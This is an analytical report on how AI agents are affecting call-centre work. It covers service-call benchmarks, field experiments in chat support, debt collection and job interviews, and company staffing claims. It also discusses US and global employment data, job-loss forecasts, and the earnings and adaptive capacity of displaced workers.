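A caller's satisfaction is weak evidence that an AI system handled the call correctly. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested current voice systems on simulated service calls and checked whether they had made the right changes to the customer's account. The simulated caller declared the goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54 per cent) failed the check. Some systems failed to make a change they had confirmed after the caller moved on to another request, or stated the wrong policy limit. The best system, Grok Voice, completed 45 per cent of its calls, at about 21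 cents each. The test calls were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in an ordinary call centre is probably lower, but real customers may also hang up satisfied and discover a mistake later, on their next bill.

The rate also depends on which contacts a company counts. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test that Alibaba ran in August 2024, covering 680,676 chats. In the test, 302 service workers supervised an automated chat agent while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Alibaba sent the agent only standard problems, which made up under 6 per cent of the total. The agent finished 35 per cent of the 11,069 chats it started without help, or about 2 per cent of everything those workers dealt with.

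The researchers matched each chat that the AI started with a similar one from a worker in the other group. The results differed sharply with how the chat ended:

| How the chat ended | Share of chats the AI started | Length of chat | Customers returning within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
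| Worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Wang and colleagues report differences in logarithms as if they were percentages, such as 64.6 per cent for the first row. The table shows them converted to actual percentages.

Customers whose chats the AI finished came back no more often than customers who had dealt with a person, so the software seems to have solved those problems about as well, but customers liked it much less. The AI's rate of repeat contacts should be compared with the rate for human agents. In 43 per cent of all the chats, nearly all of them run by people, the customer returned about the same issue within a week.

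Containment can also understate the saving, because the AI had already done part of the work in the chats it passed on. Workers averaged about five and a half rounds of messages in those chats, or 3.5 rounds across all the chats the AI started, compared with 7.2 in an average chat. If the chats the AI started would otherwise have been of average length, it took over about half of the exchanges while containing only 35 per cent of the chats. This estimate ignores the time workers spent watching the AI. The effect also applied to only a small part of their work, and the average length of all chats fell by only 3 per cent.

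This was a 2024 system, and today's models could probably handle many more of the problems that Alibaba kept away from it. A useful test of any model still compares it with people on similar contacts, and counts repeat calls and correct account changes as well as calls that ended.

### Calls to borrowers and job applicants

Debt collection is a harder test for AI than answering a call about a late parcel, because the caller has to persuade people to pay when they would rather not. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers. Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger, newly overdue debts. For half of these, AI made the calls until the fifth day, after which people took over. For the other half, people made the calls from the start.

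By day five, AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers. The gap narrowed to 2 points by day ten, once people were making the calls, and to 0.8 points by day 30. It barely closed over the next eleven months, and borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues found a larger lasting gap, still 5 points after a year, when they compared debts of just over 300 yuan (about $42), which people eventually took over, with debts just under that limit, which mostly stayed with AI. AI did worst with borrowers who had poor credit scores. Even after subtracting callers' salaries, it only matched people on small debts and brought in less on larger ones.

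The share of borrowers who promised to pay on the first call was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with human callers, and borrowers broke more of the promises they made to the AI. Choi and colleagues suspect that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. However, this AI had a plainly artificial voice, sorted every answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, before companies put language models on the phone. The experiment is good evidence that a poor first call can do lasting damage to a customer relationship, but it provides little evidence of how well a current model would persuade the same borrowers.

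The software did better in recruitment. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI voice agents as job interviewers. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice of the two, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned to a human or an AI interviewer without a choice. In every group, human recruiters judged the interviews and decided whom to hire.

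Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive once hired. Jabarian and Henkel reported in an earlier version of their paper that professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The AI covered the same topics with each applicant while still responding to what they said, so the recruiters had better information to judge. But the saving was smaller than it looks, because recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews and technical faults disrupted roughly 7 per cent of them (eWeek, *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*).

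An interviewer mainly collects information, and a person makes the decision afterwards. Many routine service calls, such as those about a change of address or a claim form, are similar. People keep the clearest advantage over AI when the customer is already angry, when the problem falls outside the standard procedures and, according to older evidence, when the customer has to be persuaded. They may also have an advantage in giving advice. In a Gartner survey of 5,801 American customers in early 2025, 54 per cent trusted human agents more than AI to recommend a product or service, and 32 per cent trusted AI more.

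It is unclear whether angry callers need a human agent. In the simulations of *VAmoS Part Deux*, voice systems completed 30 per cent of calls from angry callers and 28 per cent of calls from calm ones, although they transferred almost twice as many of the angry callers to a human. Real customers might also stay angry at the company after the call, which the simulations don't capture. Background television caused far more trouble, because the systems mistook the broadcast for the caller's voice and replied to it. Nine of them completed fewer than 5 per cent of such calls. Better noise filtering may well solve that problem.

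### Salesforce, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling roughly half of the conversations. Salesforce said it had stopped filling vacant support posts and had moved hundreds of people to other departments. Those transfers account for only a small part of the roughly 4,000 posts.

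If the total number of conversations stayed the same, the remaining 56 per cent of staff had to handle 50 per cent of them. The claim is therefore possible only if the harder conversations left to them took no more than about 11 per cent longer than the old average. Salesforce also sells the software, so Benioff has a reason to credit it with the whole cut.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. In late 2025 Klarna put the assistant's work at 853 full-time agents. It had added human agents without reducing the assistant's workload,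 although many reports had treated the hiring as a retreat from AI. Outsourcing firms handled much of Klarna's customer service, so a smaller need for agents would mainly affect those firms' payrolls.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia declared 45 call-centre jobs redundant after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the case to the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs had not been redundant, and offered the staff their posts back. The number of jobs was tiny for a bank of that size, but the case matters because the staff had a union that could check the bank's claim against what was happening on the phones. Few call-centre workers in outsourcing firms have such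 a union.

### What 275 managers reported

Individual companies make the news because they are unusual. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) covers a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders from July and August 2026. Only 21 per cent of their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 per cent over the previous 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size and the others kept their numbers steady, that would be an overall reduction of 3.5 per cent.

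Organisations reduced staff mostly by indirect means, with 45 per cent freezing hiring and 20 per cent making forced cuts. About 7 per cent had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11 per cent planned to do so within 18 months. If all the organisations that rehired had made their cuts because of AI, a third of those that cut jobs for that reason have already taken people back. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half would do so by 2027.

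The hiring freezes are hard to reconcile with the small number of cuts. At the usual turnover, a call centre that stops hiring completely loses a quarter of its agents in about half a year. If 45 per cent of organisations had frozen agent recruitment for that long, many more than 21 per cent would have fewer agents. Most freezes may have been recent or covered only some posts, or managers may not count an unfilled vacancy as a reduction "because of AI".

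In a Gartner survey from autumn 2025, only 20 per cent of service leaders had reduced agent staffing because of AI, while 55 per cent had stable numbers and more customers to serve (Gartner, 2025). The 20 per cent figure made the headlines, but in further results from what appears to be the same survey, 63 per cent were letting frontline numbers fall gradually through attrition. The wording of the question evidently changes the answer a great deal.

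A survey of managers can show which methods they say their organisations use, but it can't count lost jobs, because the head of a 50-person team and the head of a 5,000-person operation each count once. It also misses job losses at an outsourcing firm when a client cancels a contract, and it depends on managers' views of why staff numbers fell. The samples are also small, with the 21 per cent representing about 58 leaders and the 7 per cent about 19. The change from 20 to 21 per cent between the two surveys is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show whether cuts are speeding up.

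Only 4 per cent of the 275 managers had so far got the return they expected from AI, Gibson (2026) reports in *AI ROI falls short for customer service*. Gartner's analysts advise managers to wait for proven results before they cut jobs. The advice is sensible, though Gartner makes its money by advising these managers. Low returns may also lead to more job cuts later, since wages are the most obvious place to find the missing savings.

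### The work that remains

Choi and colleagues measured how upgrading an AI affects the human callers who take over from it. When the Chinese lender upgraded its AI callers in the autumn of 2021, the AI callers collected 3 percentage points more by the fifth day. The human callers who took over on the sixth day collected 3 points less, because the borrowers who were easiest to persuade had already paid. The total hardly changed, but the human callers earn a bonus based on how much they collect, so a better AI cuts their pay unless the company lowers its targets.

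At Alibaba, workers struggled most with upset customers. Workers who took over these chats sent about nine messages, compared with ten in chats that the software had passed on for technical reasons. They also replied more slowly and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think that workers gave up on conversations that already seemed lost, since the software passed these customers on only after much of the frustration had built up. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, did better. The comparison is imperfect because some of these customers were probably angrier from the start than the matched customers in the other group.

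Workers who also supervised the AI did slightly better in the chats it never touched, finishing 1.8 per cent sooner and earning ratings 0.09 points higher. They also switched away from those customers less often. Alibaba could lose this benefit if it made some workers full-time supervisors of the AI. Wang and colleagues warn that these specialists would deal with one frustrated customer after another and might forget how to do the ordinary work.

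Agent assist, software that suggests what an experienced colleague would say, can make the change easier for agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers wrote more politely to agents who had such a tool and asked for a manager less often. Automation also removes the calls on which new agents used to learn, so beginners who start with disputed bills and angry callers will need help. Agent assist may provide part of it. It will be least useful on the rarest problems, because the tool in that study made no suggestion when it had too few past examples.

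## How many call-centre jobs have gone, and where?

The best figures for the United States come from a government survey of employers, since surveys of managers can't be used to count lost jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the number of customer service representatives at 2,595,750 in May 2025. That was 130,180 (4.8 per cent) fewer than a year earlier, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent, according to *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in the Daily Herald. Customer service lost more jobs than any of the 17 other occupations the bureau had identified as likely to be affected by AI. The next largest loss was 31,030, among general secretaries.

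The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,858,710 customer service representatives in May 2023. The occupation had already shrunk by about 132,800 jobs, or 4.6 per cent, by May 2024, and it lost roughly 263,000, or 9 per cent, over the two years from May 2023.

These figures are only a rough guide to call-centre jobs. The occupation covers anyone who gives customers routine information or handles their complaints, including staff at a shop's service desk. It leaves out technical support agents, many of whom work on the phone. In 2023 fewer than one in ten customer service representatives worked in business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres. Retailers, insurers and banks employed many of the others directly.

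The survey is also slow to show changes. Each estimate combines six rounds of answers collected over three years, so the May 2025 figure includes answers from November 2022. If employers began cutting customer service staff in 2024, the published count does not yet show the full reduction.

### Where the figure of 218,000 comes from

A larger estimate, by the firm CMP Research, is that 218,000 frontline jobs disappeared between 2024 and 2025. Lewis reports it in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a blog post from a company that sells voice AI. The post adds that the workforce has already dropped below the 2,673,300 that the government projected for 2034.

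The figure seems to mix two official series. CMP's count for 2025, 2,595,750, comes from the employer survey. Its starting point appears to be 2,814,000, from the series that the bureau uses for its projections, which is broader because it includes self-employed people. The bureau projected a 5 per cent fall between 2024 and 2034, and 2,673,300 is exactly 95 per cent of 2,814,000. Subtracting the 2025 count from 2,814,000 gives 218,250. In 2024 the projections series was about 88,000 higher than the employer survey, and CMP's method counts that difference as lost jobs.

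Comparing like with like gives a loss of 130,180 jobs in the employer survey, or about 148,000 in the projections series, which fell from 2,814,000 to 2,666,000. CMP's broader point still holds after this correction. By 2025, the projections series had fallen in about a year to roughly the level that the government had expected it to reach over a decade, in 2034. The two levels are too close to say which is lower, because the projected 5 per cent fall is a rounded figure.

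In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaced that projection with a new one, which is also a fall of 5 per cent but from a lower base. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* shows customer service shrinking from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. Only cashiers and general office clerks are projected to lose more jobs. The projected loss in customer service averages about 14,200 jobs a year, a ninth of the latest annual loss in the employer survey.

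The new projection is so mild because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will advance at its historical pace, and its staff adjust for AI only where they find convincing evidence of a lasting change. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology moves much faster than in the past. Its figure for 2035 is therefore best read as an estimate of what would happen if AI changed jobs no faster than earlier technologies did.

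The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects about 289,500 openings a year in this shrinking occupation, all to replace people who leave. If employers leave half of those openings unfilled, the occupation loses about 145,000 jobs a year, which is close to the recent rate of loss.

### Fewer agents worldwide, more outsourcing staff in the Philippines

Call-centre employment has fallen worldwide, which would not have happened if American jobs had simply moved to cheaper countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since the series began in 2009. The decline started in high-income countries, and the latest quarter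 showed the steepest drop so far.

Revelio, a workforce data company, builds its estimates largely from public records such as online professional profiles. People who lose a job may take months to update their profiles, so the real fall may have started a little earlier than it appears in the data. Agents in poorer countries are also less likely to have a profile. The percentage is therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

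Other reports from the same year describe rapid growth in offshore call-centre work. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article, cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, who found that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million. Slok attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total demand for it, as happened with coal when steam engines improved. On this view, AI makes each call cheaper to handle, so companies pay for more of them.

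Most of the disagreement disappears once the dates and definitions are clear. Slok's job figures end in 2025, and the August version of the article has no newer ones. It updates the unemployment figures instead, but these are a weak test of job losses in outsourcing. The industry employs about 2 million people in a Philippine labour force of around 50 million, so losing 100,000 outsourcing jobs would add only 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. The Philippine rate Rogelberg quotes has in fact risen, from about 4 per cent for March in the first version to about 5 per cent for July.

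The 2 million also includes people in software services and back-office work such as bookkeeping, because the figure comes from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, whose members provide those services too. Revelio found that in middle-income countries call-centre jobs stopped growing or declined after ChatGPT's release, while other white-collar jobs kept growing. An industry total that combines them can rise while the number of call-centre agents falls.

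The association has become less confident. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that the association counted about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and expects 1.96 million a year later. That would be growth of 3 per cent, compared with an average of nearly 8 per cent a year over the previous nine years. For 2028 the association once planned on 2.5 million jobs and now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. Even the top of that range is 360,000 jobs below the plan, and the bottom is below the 2025 count. The association's president, Jack Madrid, blames AI adoption, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries.

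There is less evidence for other offshore centres. For India, Slok gives only the national unemployment rate, which is an even weaker guide to call-centre jobs there than in the Philippines. Rogelberg gives no headcount for India or South Africa.

The growth in the Philippines also doesn't show that the Jevons paradox is at work, because the Philippine figures would rise too if clients were only moving existing calls from Texas to Manila. A Filipino agent earns between $243 and $1,948 a month, according to Rogelberg, while the American average is about $2,866. If the paradox held, the number of agents worldwide would rise, but Revelio counts fewer.

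Low wages may protect offshore jobs for some time. Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per customer problem resolved, which is more than many offshore agents cost today. If so, companies will save more by replacing American agents than Filipino ones, which fits a decline that began in rich countries. The prediction is uncertain, though, because the price of running AI models has so far tended to fall.

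### Young workers in exposed jobs

We can see from the headcounts that jobs have gone, but not why. The best-known attempt to find AI's effect on American employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Its title compares young workers to the canaries that gave miners early warning of gas.

The data come from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many American employers. Its records give the age, job and employer of millions of workers month by month. The researchers sorted occupations by exposure to AI and followed employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

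A software company might stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers also compared workers within the same company and month. If a retailer cuts its young warehouse staff by 10 per cent and its young customer service staff by 25 per cent, the method treats the 10 per cent as a company-wide decline and counts only the remaining difference. That difference is about 17 per cent, since 75 is about 17 per cent less than 90.

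In the August 2026 update, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This gap had widened steadily since the first version of the paper a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19 per cent is a relative decline, and the actual fall in jobs was smaller. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, shows that young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19 per cent relative to the others (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81), and about half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. ADP Research reports that the decline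 continued in July 2026, when employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 per cent lower than a year before, the 34th month in a row of contraction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have proved that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the exposed and less exposed groups were already diverging before generative AI. The pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys, although some government payroll data show something similar.

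The most serious objection concerns timing. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that hiring of young workers began to decline around 2022, when AI models could do little. Two papers it cites found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train beginners. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such causes, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024.

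That result weakens the claim that AI hurt young workers as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but makes a later effect more believable. By 2024 companies were using much better models. Revelio's count of call-centre jobs peaked in December 2023, and Klarna announced its assistant in February 2024.

However, comparing workers within one company cannot rule out offshoring as the cause of job losses. A retailer that moves its call-centre work to Manila and keeps its warehouse looks the same in this comparison as one that uses a chatbot to answer its calls. The problem is greater for customer service than for most other exposed occupations, because companies have been moving this work abroad for decades.

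The study may also miss many of the lost call-centre jobs. SIEPR reproduces its customer service chart, which shows employment falling among early-career workers but staying fairly stable or growing among older ones. That is hard to reconcile with the official count, which fell by 9 per cent in two years. If people aged 22 to 25 made up a seventh of the occupation, they would have had to lose almost two thirds of their jobs to account for the whole fall. The chart follows a fixed group of companies that used ADP for five years, so it leaves out call centres that closed, for example because their owner lost a contract. Experienced agents lose their jobs in those closures along with beginners.

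### What Anthropic's measure counts

Customer service ranks near the top of most lists of jobs exposed to AI. Journalists now most often quote the list from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Customer service representatives scored 70.1 per cent on Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure", second only to computer programmers at 74.5 per cent (Nicastro, *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI*).

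Anthropic based its measure of jobs' exposure to AI on what people use Claude for, whereas earlier measures estimated what language models could do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains the method. Anthropic's researchers took conversations with Claude and requests from other companies' software, kept those related to work, and matched each one to a task in a government list of what every occupation involves. A task counted only if experts or a model had rated it as one that AI could speed up, and it counted for more when Claude mostly did the task itself than when it mostly helped a person.

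Suppose an agent spends 60 per cent of the day answering questions and 40 per cent settling disputes. If people mostly hand the first task to Claude, which counts in full, and mostly use Claude for help with the second, which counts half, the job scores 60 plus 20, or 80 per cent. The weights are only illustrative.

The score of 70.1 per cent is based only on use by Anthropic's own customers, and does not measure the share of calls that AI handles or the share of agents who use it. Anthropic can see a request to answer a customer's question, but not whether a call-centre agent, a small shopkeeper or an automated system sent it. One large company that runs its support chats through Claude could raise the score for the whole occupation, even if most call centres had never used it.

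Anthropic's researchers found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they did find suggestive evidence that young people were about 14 per cent less likely to find work in them than in 2022. This result, which comes from a separate government household survey, agrees with the payroll study.

High exposure to AI is, on its own, a poor predictor of job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts customer service representatives and web developers in the same top category for exposure, but it projects that web developer jobs will grow by nearly 4 per cent by 2035, according to TechInformed. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses a similar measure built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and finds that occupations with high scores gained jobs overall between 2019 and 2024. The main difference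 between customer service and web development is that demand for customer service hardly grows when the work gets cheaper.

### Offshoring, websites and weak hiring

Offshoring, one of the other explanations for the fall, would cut American jobs but leave the world total unchanged or higher, since companies often hire more people when wages are lower. It can explain some of the American loss but not the fall in Revelio's global count.

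Customers can now check a balance or change a booking on a website or an app, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics names self-service among the reasons for its projected decline. But these systems existed long before 2023, and worldwide call-centre employment grew throughout the 2010s while they spread. They could be the main cause only if they had suddenly started replacing many more calls. AI may have made that happen, but a chatbot on a website is also self-service, so the two causes have become hard to separate.

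A weak job market would also reduce hiring in other office jobs. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in the Daily Herald found that job openings had fallen everywhere, but had dropped below their pre-pandemic level in the occupations that AI is most likely to replace. SIEPR reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The Goldman Sachs finding suggests that AI has reduced hiring in particular jobs. The SIEPR figures are what a general slowdown would produce, but they could also mean that displaced agents quickly found other work or stopped looking.

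Individual closures seldom show whether AI caused the job losses. Broady and colleagues mention that H&M announced 181 layoffs at its customer service centre in Chicago in February 2026 without saying whether AI was a factor.

By a crude estimate, AI could plausibly account for a fifth to a half of the jobs the American occupation lost from 2024 to 2025. The managers in Gartner's 2026 survey reported cutting an average of about 3.5 per cent of agents over 18 months because of AI, or 2.3 per cent a year. That is a little under half of the 4.8 per cent that the occupation lost that year, the latest on record. AI's actual share was probably smaller than this, because the survey covers a later period, when the tools were better. But the survey also misses jobs lost at outsourcing firms, which would make the share larger. No published figures narrow the range much further.

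AI may also have lowered the pay of agents who kept their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), published by Slok's employer, Apollo, used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found 6.7 per cent lower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with the lowest earners doing worst, and no detectable effect on employment. The employment result differs from the official count for customer service because it averages over hundreds of occupations, most of which did not shrink.

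### The forecast that half of agents could lose their work

The research company Forrester expects up to half of all call-centre workers to lose their jobs to AI by 2030, according to a July 2026 Bloomberg report summarised by the Russian news site Lenta.ru. The same article reported that Microsoft had cut its customer support workforce by a fifth in recent years, from about 50,000 to 40,000, and that Uber had just announced a 10 per cent cut in its customer service division.

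Losing half the jobs in about four years means losing roughly 15 per cent a year. The table compares that rate with the pace of losses so far and with other forecasts.

| Series or forecast | Who it covers | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, count | US customer service representatives | 2023–2025 | −4.7% |
| Revelio Labs, estimate | Call-centre workers worldwide | End of 2023 to 2026 | about −2% |
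| Bureau of Labor Statistics, projection | US customer service representatives | 2025–2035 | −0.5% |
| Philippine industry, forecast | All outsourcing workers in the Philippines | 2025–2028 | −1% to +4% |
| Cavell, forecast | Contact-centre agents worldwide | 2025–2029 | +2.4% |
| Forrester, forecast | Call-centre workers | 2026–2030 | about −15% |

For Forrester's figure to come true as a fall in headcount, American call-centre employment would have to fall three times as fast as it has been falling, and world employment about seven times as fast. Forrester's own *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* warns that estimates vary enormously and that many call centres will not reach the projected rates of automation.

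Cavell's forecast is the most optimistic, but the evidence so far points the other way. CX Today's *Bombshell study finds that global contact center agent roles will increase* reports that Cavell expected the number of agents to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. Cavell made the forecast in the second quarter of 2025, when Revelio's count had already been falling for several quarters. Even this forecast includes an estimate that automation would prevent 1.9 million additional jobs, more than half of the growth that would otherwise have happened.

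Job losses could still speed up sharply, and call-centre turnover is high enough that even a fall of 15 per cent a year would not require mass layoffs. But AI systems would have to handle many more of the harder calls, and they have failed most of these in tests so far. If the fall starts in the companies most willing to automate, it would also look slow at first in national figures. The American survey would be among the last to show it, because it pools three years of answers.

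## Where do displaced workers go?

Half of the call-centre agents in middle-income countries who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Revelio Labs reports that only 10.8 per cent move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 per cent.

The better-paid jobs add little to the group's total earnings. If 1,000 agents on the same pay change jobs and the 108 who move up gain 10 per cent each, the group's total pay rises by 1.1 per cent. An average pay cut of 2.2 per cent among the 500 who move to similar work would cancel that gain.

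The true results are probably worse, because Revelio's data come largely from online profiles, which many agents in poorer countries don't have. People who leave call centres for software jobs are also much more likely to update a profile than those who go into street trading or unpaid care, who have little reason to. Profiles seldom state pay, so the pay changes are presumably estimated from job titles.

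Profiles also rarely show why someone left. Up to half of all agents leave in a normal year, so many of these moves were probably voluntary, and people who choose when to leave can wait for a good offer. The 10.8 per cent is therefore better read as an upper estimate for agents who lose their jobs to a tool.

Counts of displaced workers leave out applicants who never get a call-centre job. Revelio cites a working paper on lower-income countries from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. It finds that the jobs most exposed to automation there are a small share of employment, but many are entry-level office jobs that have led women and young people into steady work. When a call centre in Manila stops hiring, the people it would have hired lose that route.

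Most people who change jobs stay in the same type of role. Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* shows that more than 63 per cent did so in 2023 and about 61.5 per cent in 2025. These figures cover all job-switchers, not only displaced workers. Staying in the same type of role gets harder when most employers who hire for it are cutting back at once, as call centres now are.

### How long the loss of earnings lasts

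The classic study of job loss is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by the economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan. They used quarterly pay records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to compare workers who had left companies that shrank by at least 30 per cent with workers who kept their jobs. Both groups had worked for one employer for at least six years. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left and dropped sharply when they went. Six years later, their earnings were still about 25 per cent below what the researchers would otherwise have expected.

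The comparison group makes the loss look somewhat larger than it was for a typical worker, because its members held steady jobs throughout, while ordinary workers sometimes change or lose jobs. But later research also found lasting losses. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, review this work and cite evidence that the losses are larger for people with long service and can last up to 20 years.

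Few call-centre agents have been in their jobs as long as the Pennsylvania workers had. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual turnover in American contact centres at 30 to 45 per cent. If every agent were equally likely to leave, 12 per cent of staff would have at least six years' service at the lower rate (0.7^6) and 3 per cent at the higher rate (0.55^6). The real share is probably larger, because new recruits leave fastest. Still, most agents have had little time to build up the seniority, pay rises and company knowledge that long-serving workers lose when they are displaced.

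The 25 per cent figure may fit some customer service staff outside the outsourcing firms. Insurers employed 12 per cent of American customer service representatives in 2024, more than business support services did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who has spent 15 years learning one insurer's policies and systems is much more like the workers in the Pennsylvania study.

A study by Kletzer and Fairlie (2003), which Manning and Aguirre cite, is a better guide for young agents. Young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3 per cent less at first, and the gap narrowed to 9.1 per cent after five years. The average American agent earns about $2,866 a month. If her loss shrank steadily from 18.3 to 9.1 per cent, it would average 13.7 per cent, or $393 a month, which is about $24,000 over the five years. This is only an illustration, because the study covered men in many occupations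 and predates these tools. But it suggests that a young agent's loss, though smaller than a veteran's, is not trivial.

Studies differ on whether better-educated workers lose more when they are displaced. One study that Manning and Aguirre review found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 per cent of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3 per cent, because the graduates had more training specific to their employer. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

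Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2024) found that displaced workers who moved into jobs requiring more skills caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. On Revelio's figures, about one agent in ten makes a move that clearly looks like a step up, so the larger group who take similar work for less pay are at greater risk of a permanent loss of earnings.

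If call centres stop hiring, young people who would have started there may earn less, even though they never lost a job. Studies of people who graduated during recessions found that some earned less for years afterwards. A hiring freeze in one occupation is milder than a recession because applicants can look elsewhere, but in the Philippines or South Africa the other jobs available may pay much less.

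### An index of who could cope

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well workers in each American occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Their adaptive-capacity index covers 356 occupations with 95.9 per cent of the workforce, and each occupation's score has four components:

- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles. The researchers take the logarithm, so going from $2,000 to $20,000 adds as much as going from $20,000 to $200,000.
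- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. One study found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.
- **Local job density:** the number of jobs of all kinds per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers live.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.

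The researchers convert each component into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and take the mean:

capacity = (z_savings + z_skills + z_density − z_age) ÷ 4

Each occupation then receives a percentile rank, weighted by employment. A score of 75 means that the average worker in that occupation is better placed than 75 per cent of American workers.

Of the 37.1 million US workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-average score for capacity to adapt to job displacement, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Another 6.1 million are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter, and 86 per cent of these workers are women.

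| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Capacity score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| All office and administrative support | 52.5 | 36 | 17.8 million |
| Producers and directors | 52 | 100 | 145,000 |
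| Web and digital interface designers | 68 | 100 | 111,000 |

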